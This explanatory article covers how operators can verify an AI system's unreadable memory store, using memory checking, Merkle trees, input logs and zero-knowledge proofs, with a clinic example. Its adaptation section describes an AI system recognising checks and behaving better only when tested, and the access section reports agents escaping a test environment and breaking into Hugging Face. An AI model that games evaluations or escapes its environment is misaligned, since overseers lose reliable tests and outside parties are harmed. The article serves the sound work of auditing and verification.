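# Verifying an AI system whose records cannot be read

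## What it means for an AI system's records to be unreadable

Many AI systems now keep records from one session to the next and use them to answer. For example, a customer-support agent keeps track of a case over months of conversations, and a coding assistant remembers the conventions of the program it works on. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such systems and found that researchers have done more on accumulating and retrieving records than on governing, repairing or deleting them. The people who depend on these systems often cannot look at the records, so they have to judge whether the records are still right from what they put in and what comes out. Checking records without reading them has no literature of its own, but cryptographers, auditors and software testers have worked on parts of the problem, mostly without AI in mind.

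Suppose a clinic has handed its 100,000 patient records to an AI system. Staff can only submit updates, such as a new dose or an allergy, and ask questions. Nobody at the clinic can open a patient's record and read it. The *store* is the body of records that the system keeps and answers from. The *operator* is the clinic, which relies on the system and must decide whether it still works. The *provider* is the outside company that runs the store, if there is one.

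### How records become unreadable

One reason records can be unreadable is that a common design stores each text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, explains that the distance between two embeddings measures how related the texts are, so a note about a penicillin allergy should be close to a note about a rash after amoxicillin. In *similarity search*, the system turns a question into an embedding, finds the nearest stored embeddings (ten, say), and passes those records to a language model, which writes the answer. The software developer Simon Willison used similarity search to list related articles on his site. Each of his 472 articles had an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and he remarks that "Nobody fully understands what those individual numbers mean". With one embedding of that length per patient, the clinic's store would hold about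 154 million numbers.

Many systems keep the original text beside the embedding, but this helps only partly. The system searches using the embeddings, so it may never retrieve a readable note whose embedding is faulty. Training can also work records into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These records are even harder to check because the weights contain no separate entry for each patient.

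Even records in plain English can be unreadable if there are too many of them. A person who spent five minutes on each of the clinic's records would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four working years, and the records would have changed long before they finished. Consumer products are also moving toward having more records than a person can read. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot has no separate storage limit on what it can reference from a user's past chats.

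The same page gives an example of custody, where someone else holds the records. ChatGPT users can open a summary of what the system remembers about them, but the summary may omit details, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* says this makes the newer, continually evolving profile harder to audit.

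An operator may hold an encrypted record and still be unable to read it. For example, developers who build on OpenAI's models can have a long conversation "compacted" to save space. According to documentation quoted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while a single encrypted item replaces the model's earlier replies, its tool calls and their results. The developer sends that item back with the next request. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and OpenAI's reference pages still cover the feature.

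These causes pile up. If the clinic's provider decrypted everything and handed it over tomorrow, the clinic would own 154 million numbers.

### What there is to verify

"Are the records all right?" is really several questions, and a store can pass on one and fail on the next.

| Property | What it requires | How the clinic's store could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Records are as written, with no unauthorised change | A disk fault turns 5 mg into 50 mg |
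| Completeness | No record that belongs in the store or in an answer is missing | A list of patients on warfarin leaves out eleven |
| Freshness | An answer reflects the latest update | Tuesday's answer gives Monday's dose |
| Correct retrieval | The system finds the records the question calls for | The allergy note is intact, but the search returns ten other notes |
| Agreement with the world | The records are true | A nurse typed the wrong blood group |
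| Deletion | A removed record is gone, including from copies and summaries | A former patient's history survives in a summary |

Integrity has the best tool, the *hash function*, which computes a short string of fixed length from data of any length. NIST's *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, compares this string, the hash, to a fingerprint that depends on the entire contents of the file. For approved functions, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. According to another NIST entry, changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. An embedding, by contrast, should barely change when the wording does. A clinic that hashed every record in March can have someone recompute the hashes in April and detect any change without reading the records.

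But a record containing the nurse's mistake also gets a valid hash. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer write, "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors." They use "integrity" broadly, to cover bad input and faulty processing as well as damage in storage. The narrower sense in the table is more useful here because these problems need different checks. Nothing inside the store can reveal that the blood group is wrong, so someone has to test the patient's blood.

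Records can also have integrity without being fresh. Suppose the provider restores last week's backup after a crash. Every record in it is authentic and matches the hash it had last week, but some of the doses are out of date. Completeness is at risk in a way peculiar to AI systems, which often merge and summarise their own records to save space (*consolidation*). Ding and colleagues warn that consolidation can drop the exact date or identifier a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on tests of overall recall.

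Correct retrieval can fail when every record is present and intact, and part of the reason is geometry. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of n records whose embeddings are points on a sphere in d dimensions, d being the length of the list of numbers. A search returns the k records that score highest for a question. Suppose it must be able to return every possible set of k records, each time with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the wanted records and the rest. Then every set needs a question vector of its own, and those vectors have to keep a distance of 2γ from one another. Only so many fit, which gives

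C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. If d is too small, some sets never come back, however staff phrase the question. For 100,000 records and γ = 0.1, which the researchers consider roughly standard, returning any set of ten takes at least 42 dimensions, and returning any set of 1,000 takes at least 2,334. With embeddings of 1,536 numbers, then, there are groups of 1,000 patients that the clinic cannot retrieve as a group by that margin.

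The theorem does not identify the groups, and they may be ones nobody would ask for. Practice looked worse than the bound, though. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents about who likes what and asked 1,000 questions on the pattern of "who likes apples?", each with exactly two right documents. The leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. BM25, a much older method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on the same documents, so the records were not at fault. (It collapsed in turn on a smaller version of the test with synonyms in place of the original words.)

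Deletion is the hardest property to observe from outside, because a system that has erased a record gives the same answers as one that keeps the record but does not mention it. ChatGPT lets users delete information or only reduce mentions of it. Its "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact but leaves the source in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that came from it. Ding and colleagues describe deletion in AI agents generally as a change to what the system retrieves, with nothing to prevent a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it.

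### Why answers alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose the clinic has asked its store, A, 5,000 questions and every answer was right. Now imagine a store B that is identical except that it has lost the record of patient 61,207's penicillin allergy, which none of the questions touched on. B would have given the same 5,000 answers. The clinic must therefore reach the same verdict on A and B, whatever method it uses to judge them from those answers, even though A is sound and B's missing record could lead to a patient's death.

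Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could distinguish from it. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that this is because any rule an observer infers from finitely many observations may be only part of the rule of a larger machine. Observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum.

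Software testers similarly hold that tests can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this is a bigger problem for AI systems than for traditional ones, for which formal verification can supply the missing proof. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for lawyers, treats any failure rate measured from outputs as a lower bound on the real rate. That is too strong if the rate comes from a sample, since a sample's failure rate can exceed the real one by chance. But the number of errors found is a lower bound on the total, so the clinic has at least as many wrong records as it has found.

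To check every record, the clinic would need the *ground truth*, the correct answers known independently of the system, for every field of every patient. A script could look up all the fields, but if the clinic already had the correct answers, it would hardly need the store. Even then, the check would cover only one moment and one way of asking.

So output checks support conclusions about unasked questions only under a further assumption, usually random sampling. If the clinic picks its questions at random and the system treats them like any others, the share of wrong answers in the sample estimates the share in the whole store. That estimate is useful, but the clinic still won't know whether the system's answers about patient 61,207 are right unless she is in the sample.

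A record of inputs lets the clinic check more. Suppose the clinic has logged every update it submitted, and the log shows 8,412 patients with a penicillin allergy. If the system reports a total of 8,411, the clinic can infer that it holds store B without asking about patient 61,207. This inference also depends on an assumption about the system's structure, that it computes totals from the same records it uses for single patients. If it takes the total from an old summary, it will answer 8,412 even though the allergy is still missing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes the general point that an AI audit is a hypothesis test, so the auditor has to specify the model and its assumptions before anyone can say how much evidence or access is enough.

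### Accidents and adaptation

A failing disk damages records regardless of which ones the clinic will check, which makes accidental faults easier to deal with. But a provider or AI system that can recognise a check might keep the most-consulted records in good order and neglect the rest, or take more care whenever a question looks like a test. A fixed list of test questions is then nearly useless, and the clinic has to hide its checks in ordinary traffic, for instance with *planted records* whose correct answers it already knows. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system adapts to the test setting, even exhaustive testing within that setting may fail to distinguish between explanations that diverge outside it.

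Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes the evaluator and the system under test each by the distinctions it can draw. A system that draws all of its evaluator's distinctions and some more can always answer as if it drew only the evaluator's. Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on what the system can tell apart but no upper bound, and pressing the system harder does not change this. A channel that the system does not control can help, provided the evaluator compares it with the others. A log kept by the clinic itself would be such a channel. Mahran's single axiom excludes any state carried over from one question to the next, so the theorems fit a *snapshot*, the contents of a store at one moment, better than a store that changes with every update.

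Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box AI audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A later experiment shows how much that depends on an honest developer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small yes/no classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's answer to a different input. A detector that saw only the query and the reported answer scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using more queries (up to 1,400 per model) or a bigger detector made no difference. Giving the detector access to the model's raw score and then to its inner layers raised its average score by about 0.19 in all.

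These were toy models with five input features, and the researchers chose the swapped answers to look plausible, so a chance score from outputs alone was almost guaranteed. The contrast with another of their tasks, estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, is more informative. Outputs were nearly enough for that task, and extra queries helped much more than deeper access did. By analogy, the clinic can hope to learn from outputs how often the system is right, but more queries may not show whether a given answer really came from patient 61,207's record.

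### Three levels of access

With access only to outputs, the clinic can ask the system any question and see its answers. Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least this much access, partly because it provides evidence about the system actually in use, whereas the same training data or design can produce models that behave quite differently. The clinic can catch contradictions in the answers, and it can catch errors when it can check an answer against another source, such as a patient at the desk.

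If the clinic has the system's outputs and a log of its inputs, it can work out what the store should contain and look for lost, altered and outdated records. It can't use the log to detect that a nurse entered the wrong blood group, because the log contains the same mistake. The clinic has to keep the log itself, because the provider would control any log it kept.

Someone with a full copy of the store can hash it, compare it with earlier snapshots, and test it with any number of questions that the provider never sees. But the copy doesn't make the embeddings readable or show that the provider answers from the same version it handed over. Checking the version requires something like a *commitment*, a published fingerprint that binds the provider to one version of its records without revealing them.

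Outsiders rarely get to choose their level of access. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.

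The log is the only improvement on bare outputs that the clinic can make without anyone's permission, since it just has to keep what it sends. But after some years the log is as big as the store, and a clinic that maintains a complete, readable log is in effect keeping its own records again.

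## Proofs that a small trusted record can expose errors in a large unreadable store

A clinic can catch its provider's mistakes without keeping a second copy of everything. In 1991, Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor set out the problem of *memory checking*, in which a user tries to detect errors in a large memory that somebody else controls by using a small, safe one. A few dozen bytes of safe memory are enough. However, the proofs assume that the store returns records exactly as they went in, and many AI systems rewrite their records.

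*How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, by Dwork, Naor and colleagues, defines the *checker* as a program between the user and the store. The checker receives every update and lookup, makes its own requests to the store, and then either returns an answer or reports a fault. If the store works properly, the checker must return the right answers. If the store misbehaves in any way, even under the control of an adversary who also picks the user's requests, the chance that the checker returns a wrong answer must stay below a set limit. A checker is more efficient if it needs less trusted memory and fewer *queries*, meaning the places in the store that it reads or writes for each request.

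An *online* checker has to catch a wrong answer before the user receives it, while an *offline* checker only has to report, at the end of a batch of requests, whether any answer in the batch was wrong.

### Checking a batch of answers

The offline checker attaches a timestamp to every value in the store. It handles lookups and updates in the same way:

1. It fetches the value in the slot, along with the value's timestamp.
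2. It reports a fault if that timestamp is not earlier than the current time.
3. It adds the value, the slot and the timestamp, as a triple, to a set R of everything read.
4. It writes the value back with the current time as its timestamp. For an update, it writes the new value instead.
5. It adds the triple it has just written to a set W of everything written.

At the end of the batch the checker reads each slot once more and adds what it finds to R. If the store has worked properly, every triple that went in has now come back exactly once, so R and W are equal. Blum and colleagues also proved that, provided no timestamp broke the rule in step 2, R and W are equal only if the store worked properly.

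Here are four requests about two patients' warfarin doses, first with no fault and then with a changed value. Both slots start empty, and an empty slot adds nothing to R.

| Time | Request | R, no fault | W, no fault | R, 5 changed to 50 | W, 5 changed to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write 5 mg for Ana | nothing | (5, Ana, 1) | nothing | (5, Ana, 1) |
| 2 | Write 2 mg for Ben | nothing | (2, Ben, 2) | nothing | (2, Ben, 2) |
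| 3 | Look up Ana | (5, Ana, 1) | (5, Ana, 3) | (50, Ana, 1) | (50, Ana, 3) |
| 4 | Write 6 mg for Ana | (5, Ana, 3) | (6, Ana, 4) | (50, Ana, 3) | (6, Ana, 4) |
| End | Final reading | (6, Ana, 4), (2, Ben, 2) | nothing | (6, Ana, 4), (2, Ben, 2) | nothing |

With no fault, R and W hold the same four triples. In the faulty run, R contains (50, Ana, 1), which the clinic never wrote, and W contains (5, Ana, 1), which the store never returned. By the end of the day the store holds the correct values, 6 mg for Ana and 2 mg for Ben, so an inspector with a full copy of it would find nothing wrong. The comparison still fails because the store returned 50 mg instead of 5 mg when somebody looked Ana up at time 3.

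The proof needs the timestamp rule in step 2. Suppose the provider guesses that the clinic is about to raise Ana's dose to 6 mg. At time 3 it returns 6 mg with timestamp 4. At time 4 it returns the (6, Ana, 3) that the checker just wrote back, and in the final reading it returns the old (5, Ana, 1). R and W now match, although two of the reads were wrong. The timestamp rule stops this at time 3, because a timestamp of 4 is still in the future.

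The checker keeps only a fingerprint of R and one of W, because the sets themselves would soon outgrow the store. It updates these fingerprints with every triple. Each fingerprint is like a running total. A secret table assigns a random number to every possible triple, and the checker adds up the numbers of the triples it has seen. Real schemes use a short secret key instead of a giant table. If the sets differ, the totals almost certainly differ. Dwork and colleagues require that two different sets share a fingerprint with probability at most 1/2^k, or about one in a trillion for k = 40. This bound holds however much computing power the adversary has, as long as the key stays secret.

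Each request takes a constant number of queries, but the final reading can take many more. Blum and colleagues' version scanned the whole store, so a clinic with 100,000 records and 500 requests a day would read 200 records per request in a daily check. Dwork and colleagues' version keeps a list of the slots in use and reads only those, at most 500 in this example. The list can stay in the untrusted store without protection. If someone tampers with it, the checker reads the wrong slots, some triple in W is missing from R, and the comparison fails.

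*Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage* (Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, 2002) extended the method to active attackers and built a hybrid of offline and online checking for file systems and databases. Newer cryptography also uses offline checking. Jolt, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, relies on it because the usual online method would take much more work per read, according to a16z crypto's *Offline Memory Checking*.

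The drawback is delay. A nightly check can show only that some answer since the morning was wrong, not which one, and by then Ana may have taken the tablets.

### Checking each answer as it arrives

To stop the 50 mg before anyone acts on it, the clinic needs an online checker. The usual one is a *Merkle tree*, a pyramid of hashes. Cox (2019) works through a tree of 16 records in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*. The bottom level holds a hash of each record. Each level above holds a hash of each pair from the level below, so 16 hashes become eight, then four, then two, then one, the *root*. The clinic keeps the root, which takes 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function, and the provider keeps everything else.

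Suppose the clinic asks for record 9, counting from 0. The provider sends the record and four hashes, which cover record 8, records 10–11, records 12–15 and records 0–7. The clinic hashes record 9, combines the result with the hash of record 8, then combines that with each of the other three hashes in turn. If the final result matches the root it already holds, the record is genuine. To pass off a changed record, the provider would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. This is infeasible, so the root also commits the provider to the contents of the whole store.

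Each doubling of the store adds one level. A million records need 20 levels, so one read needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a demonstration by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof. To update a record, the clinic first verifies the old version, then uses the same 20 hashes to compute the new root from the new version.

The clinic can also use the root to detect outdated answers after a provider restores an old backup. Suppose that on Tuesday the clinic raises Ana's dose from 5 mg to 6 mg and replaces Monday's root with Tuesday's. If the provider then restores Monday's backup, the next lookup returns 5 mg with Monday's hashes. The clinic can detect the error because those hashes lead to Monday's root, which doesn't match Tuesday's. Checking a signature on Monday's record wouldn't reveal the error, because the signature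 would still be valid.

Dwork and colleagues attribute the logarithmic cost to replays like this, and they describe a variant of the tree that detects replays by counting writes. Each point in the tree carries a count of the writes beneath it and a tag that only the clinic's secret key can produce. The clinic keeps the top count itself. If Ana's record has had four writes and its neighbour three, the point above them has a count of seven. An old version of Ana's record comes with a count of three, so the neighbour would need a count of four for the total to be seven. The neighbour has never had four writes, so no valid tag exists for that count.

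This variant also lets the operator choose whether reads or writes take less work. A tree that branches 32 ways instead of two holds a million records in four levels. Depending on where the tags go, either a read touches about four points and a write about 128, or the other way round. A clinic looks records up far more often than it changes them, so it would choose the arrangement with less work per read.

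Merkle trees have worked at this scale for years in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers rely on these logs. On 30 June 2021 Google's monitoring found a single flipped bit in one of them, about 65.6 million entries in. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains that nobody could repair the log, because a repair would have required finding an entry to fit the damaged hash, which is also infeasible. Google retired the log. A clinic in that position would know that something in its store was damaged but would still need a backup.

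### What the lower bounds mean for an operator

In *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, Naor and Rothblum proved that if an adversary has unlimited computing power, the bits of trusted memory multiplied by the bits read per check must be at least on the order of n, the size of the store in bits. For example, 100,000 records of 1 KB each take up 800 million bits. With 256 bits of trusted memory, the size of a Merkle root, verifying one record would require reading about 3 million bits, or nearly 400 records' worth (ignoring constant factors).

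A simple scheme matches the bound. It cuts the store into chunks, keeps a short secret fingerprint of each chunk, and rereads the whole chunk to check any record in it. Larger chunks mean fewer fingerprints but more reading. Naor and Rothblum showed that nothing does fundamentally better by turning any such checker into a solution to a communication problem. In this problem, Alice and Bob each hold a long file and send a short message to a referee, who has to decide whether the files are identical. Earlier work had shown that if Alice and Bob share no random bits, the product of their message lengths must be at least of the order of n. Naor and Rothblum extended this result to a version of the problem that fits memory checkers.

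A Merkle tree beats the bound by a wide margin because it relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Naor and Rothblum proved that an efficient checker can beat the bound, even slightly, only if functions of (almost) this kind exist. The tree's guarantee therefore holds only until someone breaks the hash function. Cox notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and broken by 2017, and expects SHA-256 to be broken eventually too. A clinic that keeps records for decades should plan to rebuild its tree with a newer function while it can still trust the old one.

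Even with one-way functions, online checking has a minimum price. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that an online checker with q queries per request needs trusted memory p of at least

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

So each extra query can cut the trusted memory by at most a factor of some power of log n. For a store of about a million bits, log n is 20. If that power were 1, a checker would need about 52,000 bits of trusted memory with one query, 2,600 with two, and 130 with three. A checker whose trusted memory is much smaller than the store (formally, at most n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0) therefore needs on the order of log n / log log n queries. Dwork and colleagues had proved this only for checkers that always visit the same places for a given record. The 2024 proof also covers checkers that choose places at random or as they go, whatever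 cryptographic assumptions are made.

When n is a million, log n / log log n is about 4.6, compared with 20 for a binary Merkle tree, so there is not much left to gain, although the constant factors are still an open question. If a read takes a constant number of queries however large the store grows, the number of queries per write must grow as a power of n. For example, in a tree that branches 1,000 ways, a million records need only two levels, but each write touches about 2,000 points.

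None of this should deter a clinic, because checking 20 hashes takes very little time compared with a call to a language model. The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone with plenty of trusted memory. A clinic with 100,000 records could keep one hash per record, 3.2 MB in all, and verify any record without requesting anything extra from the provider. The 32-byte root is better mainly because it is easier to protect. For example, staff could print it and lock it in a drawer.

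Offline checkers avoid both limits. Boyle and colleagues say that none of their lower bounds apply to offline checkers, and that offline schemes need only constant overhead on average and no cryptographic assumptions. The trusted memory required is on the order of log n + log(1/ε) bits, where n is the number of records and ε is the chance of missing an error. For a million records and a one-in-a-trillion chance, that is about 60 bits. An online checker must fetch evidence at every lookup to confirm that the answer is the latest version, while an offline checker checks all the answers together at the end. The clinic could reasonably check doses and allergies online and leave appointment notes to the nightly batch.

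### When the system rewrites its own records

The proofs require every change to the store to pass through the checker, but in an AI system the clinic may not be the only one writing to the store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that an agent reads and edits like ordinary files as it works. If the agent adds a note that the checker has not seen, the next lookup produces the wrong root, and the checker reports a fault even though nothing is wrong. The operator can avoid this by placing the checker between the agent and its store, but the checker then certifies whatever the agent writes, whether or not it is sensible.

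Answers must also be exact copies of the stored records. "5 mg" and "5mg" have different hashes, and the clinic cannot check a paraphrase such as "Ana takes five milligrams a day" against a root. The checker therefore has to check the bytes of each record before the language model rewords them, and the model's wording goes unchecked. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' memory with machine-checked integrity theorems, enforces exactness by allowing the memory to return only fixed messages, reference codes, decisions and verbatim stored text. One of its guarantees also assumes that the user intends every item the system accepts as endorsed. A language model that decides which items to accept can violate this assumption, and the theorem does not establish the model's accuracy.

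Similarity search creates a gap of its own, because the clinic asks a question instead of naming a slot. It can prove that the ten notes it received are genuine, but not that they were the right ten. (Zero-knowledge proofs can cover the search itself.)

Consolidation is the worst case because it rewrites entries by design, so their hashes no longer match. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature, still a research preview, in which Claude reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries and adds new insights. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a service that rewrites a memory when new information duplicates, complements or contradicts it, and deletes the memory when new information invalidates it. If Ana's record holds the notes "rash after amoxicillin" and "sister allergic to penicillin", and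 the system merges them into "allergic to penicillin", the new note's hash matches neither original, but the hash would have changed even if the merge had been flawless.

The clinic could let the checker raise an alarm at every merged record, but staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Or it could treat the consolidated store as a fresh set of writes and compute a new root. The checker would then protect "allergic to penicillin" against any later change, whether or not Ana has the allergy. Signatures do not help either. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that a summary an agent writes itself passes a signature check whatever went into it. Experiments are needed to measure how often consolidation gets things wrong, because hashes cannot show this.

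### A word-for-word log of the inputs

What the clinic sent stays the same however often the AI system rewrites Ana's record. If the clinic logs every update word for word before the AI system receives it, the conditions of the proofs hold again, at least for the log. The clinic makes every entry itself, entries come back as exact copies, and nothing merges them.

A Merkle tree also solves the problem of the log's size, because the clinic needs to keep only the root and the number of entries somewhere safe. The log can sit on cheap storage, even the provider's, since the clinic can detect any alteration by checking the log against the root. The log still needs a backup, because lost entries can't be recovered from the root.

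Cox's design includes a proof that entries have only been added to a log. When a log grows from 7 entries to 13, the clinic needs six hashes to recompute both the old root and the new one from shared parts, which shows that the first seven entries are unchanged. A dishonest provider could still show different logs to two branches of the clinic. But each branch checks that every later version contains what it has already seen, so the provider would have to maintain both logs forever, and the branches could expose it by comparing roots once.

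Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, adapted these ideas to conversations with language models, which are more complicated than a list of updates because users edit old questions, regenerate replies and delete chats. Their system hashes each question and answer together with the hash of the previous pair. It combines the branches of a conversation into one root, and all the conversations into an account root that both the user and the provider sign. Deleting a conversation replaces its root with a deletion marker, so the log still shows that a conversation existed. The user's devices compare signed roots to detect whether the provider has shown them different histories. In a Python prototype, the cryptography took at most a few milliseconds per operation and added about 190 bytes (0.9%) to 21 KB of text. The system does not check whether the model's reasoning is correct.

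A log can still fail when a record is added. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of public certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of those, the log had signed a promise to include a certificate but never included it. Ayer recommends that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored a new root, and estimates that this and a few other simple measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The clinic should not count an update as logged until it has the new root.

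Commercial memory services also keep histories, but these are a poor substitute. Anthropic's stores save an "immutable" version at each change, though the company may delete versions after 30 days, except recent versions of memories still in use. Google Cloud's revisions are more useful because they preserve what its system extracted from a source before merging it, but they expire after 365 days by default and become inaccessible within 48 hours of the memory's deletion. In both cases, the provider holds the history. The history also includes only what the system recorded, so an allergy the system missed would not appear in it.

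Some research systems come closer to what the clinic needs. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), consolidation rewrites the memory bank, but a log of the raw sessions remains, and every entry in the bank links back to the sessions behind it. *Springdrift* (2026) keeps everything in append-only files, so an operator can rebuild the system's current state by replaying the recorded operations in order. If the rebuilt state differs from the running one, something has gone wrong outside the log. Replay can't detect a bad summary, though, because it reproduces the summary exactly. An intact record can also come to count for less over time. By default, Springdrift halves its confidence in a fact every 30 days, so a penicillin allergy stored this way would have an eighth of its original confidence after 90 days, even though every hash would still match.

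The log lets the clinic compare a summary with its sources, which a root alone does not allow. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses a language model for this comparison. The model is given the new text, the memory before and after an update, and the changes made. It then judges whether the update kept the important new information, left earlier information alone unless there was a reason to change it, and added only what the sources support. A careful judge would notice that the penicillin allergy belonged to Ana's sister. But the result is one model's judgment of another's work and has none of the guarantees that a hash provides.

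The log also cannot reveal an update that staff forgot to send. Even a complete log shows only what the clinic told the system. It can prove that the clinic reported Ben's allergy on 3 May, but not that the system used that information when it answered a question about him on 4 May.

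## Proofs that an answer was computed from a fixed set of records

A provider can prove that an answer came from particular records without showing those records to anyone. It publishes a fingerprint of its store, then proves that a stated procedure, applied to the records behind that fingerprint, gives the answer. By late 2026, researchers could produce such a proof in seconds for a search over millions of embeddings. However, the proof does not show that the records are correct, so an answer based on a wrong record can be wrong even when its proof is valid.

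### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The fingerprint is a *commitment*, which must bind the provider to one version of its records and hide them. A hash binds the provider but doesn't always hide the records. For example, someone who has the hash of "Ana, warfarin, 5 mg" can hash the same line with every plausible dose until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

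In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a *prover* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) gives the example of a company that proves its employees' average salary without disclosing any individual salary.

For the clinic, suppose a public health agency asks how many patients have a penicillin allergy, and the provider replies 8,412. Each record contains a flag b, which is 1 if the patient has the allergy and 0 if not. The provider has to prove three things:

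1. For every flag, b × (b − 1) = 0, so each flag is either 0 or 1.
2. The flags add up to 8,412.
3. The records that contain these flags produce the published commitment.

Without the first equation, the provider could make up for 49 missing patients by giving one flag the value 50. All three conditions are equations that use only addition and multiplication, because cryptographers can write even a hash function in that form. A fixed set of such equations is called an *arithmetic circuit*.

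The agency can't check the equations directly because it never sees the flags. The provider encodes all the values as polynomials and commits to them. A certain identity between the polynomials holds at every point if all the equations hold, but fails almost everywhere if any equation fails, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The agency therefore needs the polynomials' values at only one random point. With a degree of one million and 2^64 points to choose from, a false claim would pass about once in 18 trillion attempts. The provider also mixes in random values so that the agency can't learn anything about the patients from the numbers it sees.

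In an interactive proof, the verifier picks the random point, while in a non-interactive proof the prover must derive it from a hash of its own commitments, so it can't pick a convenient one. Gu and colleagues prefer non-interactive proofs because an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part. Anyone can check a non-interactive proof, so a clinic could pass it on to a regulator or a court.

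### Proving a similarity search

A similarity search is harder to prove than a count. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving one. Without a proof, a provider could search fewer records to save money, answer from an old snapshot or push some results up the list, and a client who saw only the results would be unlikely to notice. The clinic doesn't need its own patients' records hidden from it, but the provider may want to protect its index. The proof is also small, at about 250 kB in the paper's largest comparison.

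First the provider prepares a snapshot. It groups the embeddings into lists, each around a central point, and calculates the difference between each embedding and the centre of its list. It compresses this difference by cutting it into eight blocks and replacing each block with the number of the closest match in a *codebook* of 256 standard blocks. An embedding of 128 numbers then takes up eight bytes. A circuit has a fixed shape, so every list must have the same length. The provider moves records out of lists that are too full and fills the gaps in the others with dummy entries. Finally, it publishes a commitment consisting of a Merkle root over the lists and their centres and a hash of the codebooks.

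A question arrives as an embedding, and the search has five steps. The numbers here are from one of the settings that Qiu and colleagues tested on a million records:

1. Compute the distance from the question to the centre of each of the 1,024 lists.
2. Select the eight nearest lists, which have 2,048 slots each.
3. For each selected list, build tables of the distances between the blocks of the question and the blocks in the codebook.
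4. Score each of the 16,384 slots by looking up its eight blocks in the tables and adding up the distances. Dummy entries get a score so bad that they can never win.
5. Return the records with the smallest totals.

The provider answers as usual and makes a proof only if the client challenges the answer, so undisputed answers require no extra work. But the provider has to keep old snapshots for as long as somebody might challenge an answer computed from them.

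Lookups and sorting make the proof take so much computation. An ordinary program can read entry 37 of a table directly. In a circuit, the choice of entry is a hidden value, so the circuit needs equations for all 256 entries, one of which supplies the result. Step 4 has 131,072 lookups, so its equations cover about 34 million table entries. Sorting needs comparisons, but a circuit can only add and multiply, so it has to break the difference between two hidden numbers into bits to compare them. A direct circuit for step 5 also makes a separate pass over all the candidates for each result it returns.

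Qiu and colleagues avoid most of this work by having the provider sort outside the circuit and prove only that the sorted list is right. For ten results, nine comparisons show that the ten are in order, and another 16,374 show that no other candidate ranks above the tenth. The provider also has to prove that the sorted list contains the same items as the original. For example, the distances 9, 3 and 5 sort to 3, 5 and 9. Subtracting each distance from a random number, say 11, and multiplying the results gives 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 for the original list and 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 for the sorted one. If the provider had changed the 3 to a 4 in the sorted list, its product would have been 84. The random number has to be chosen after the provider has committed to both lists, because otherwise the provider could look for a false list with the right product. A similar check shows that every value the provider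 claims to have looked up appears in the tables.

The researchers compared this approach with a circuit that does the sorting and lookups directly, using a server with 256 cores and 1 TiB of memory. In the largest case the direct circuit could handle, a store with 65,536 slots, the new approach cut proving time from 527 seconds to 24, making it about 22 times faster. Peak memory fell by 40%, from 747 GiB to 447 GiB, which still requires a very large machine. Verification took 11 milliseconds. With 8,192 slots, proving was only 3.6 times faster, and in a deliberately tiny case the direct circuit was slightly faster.

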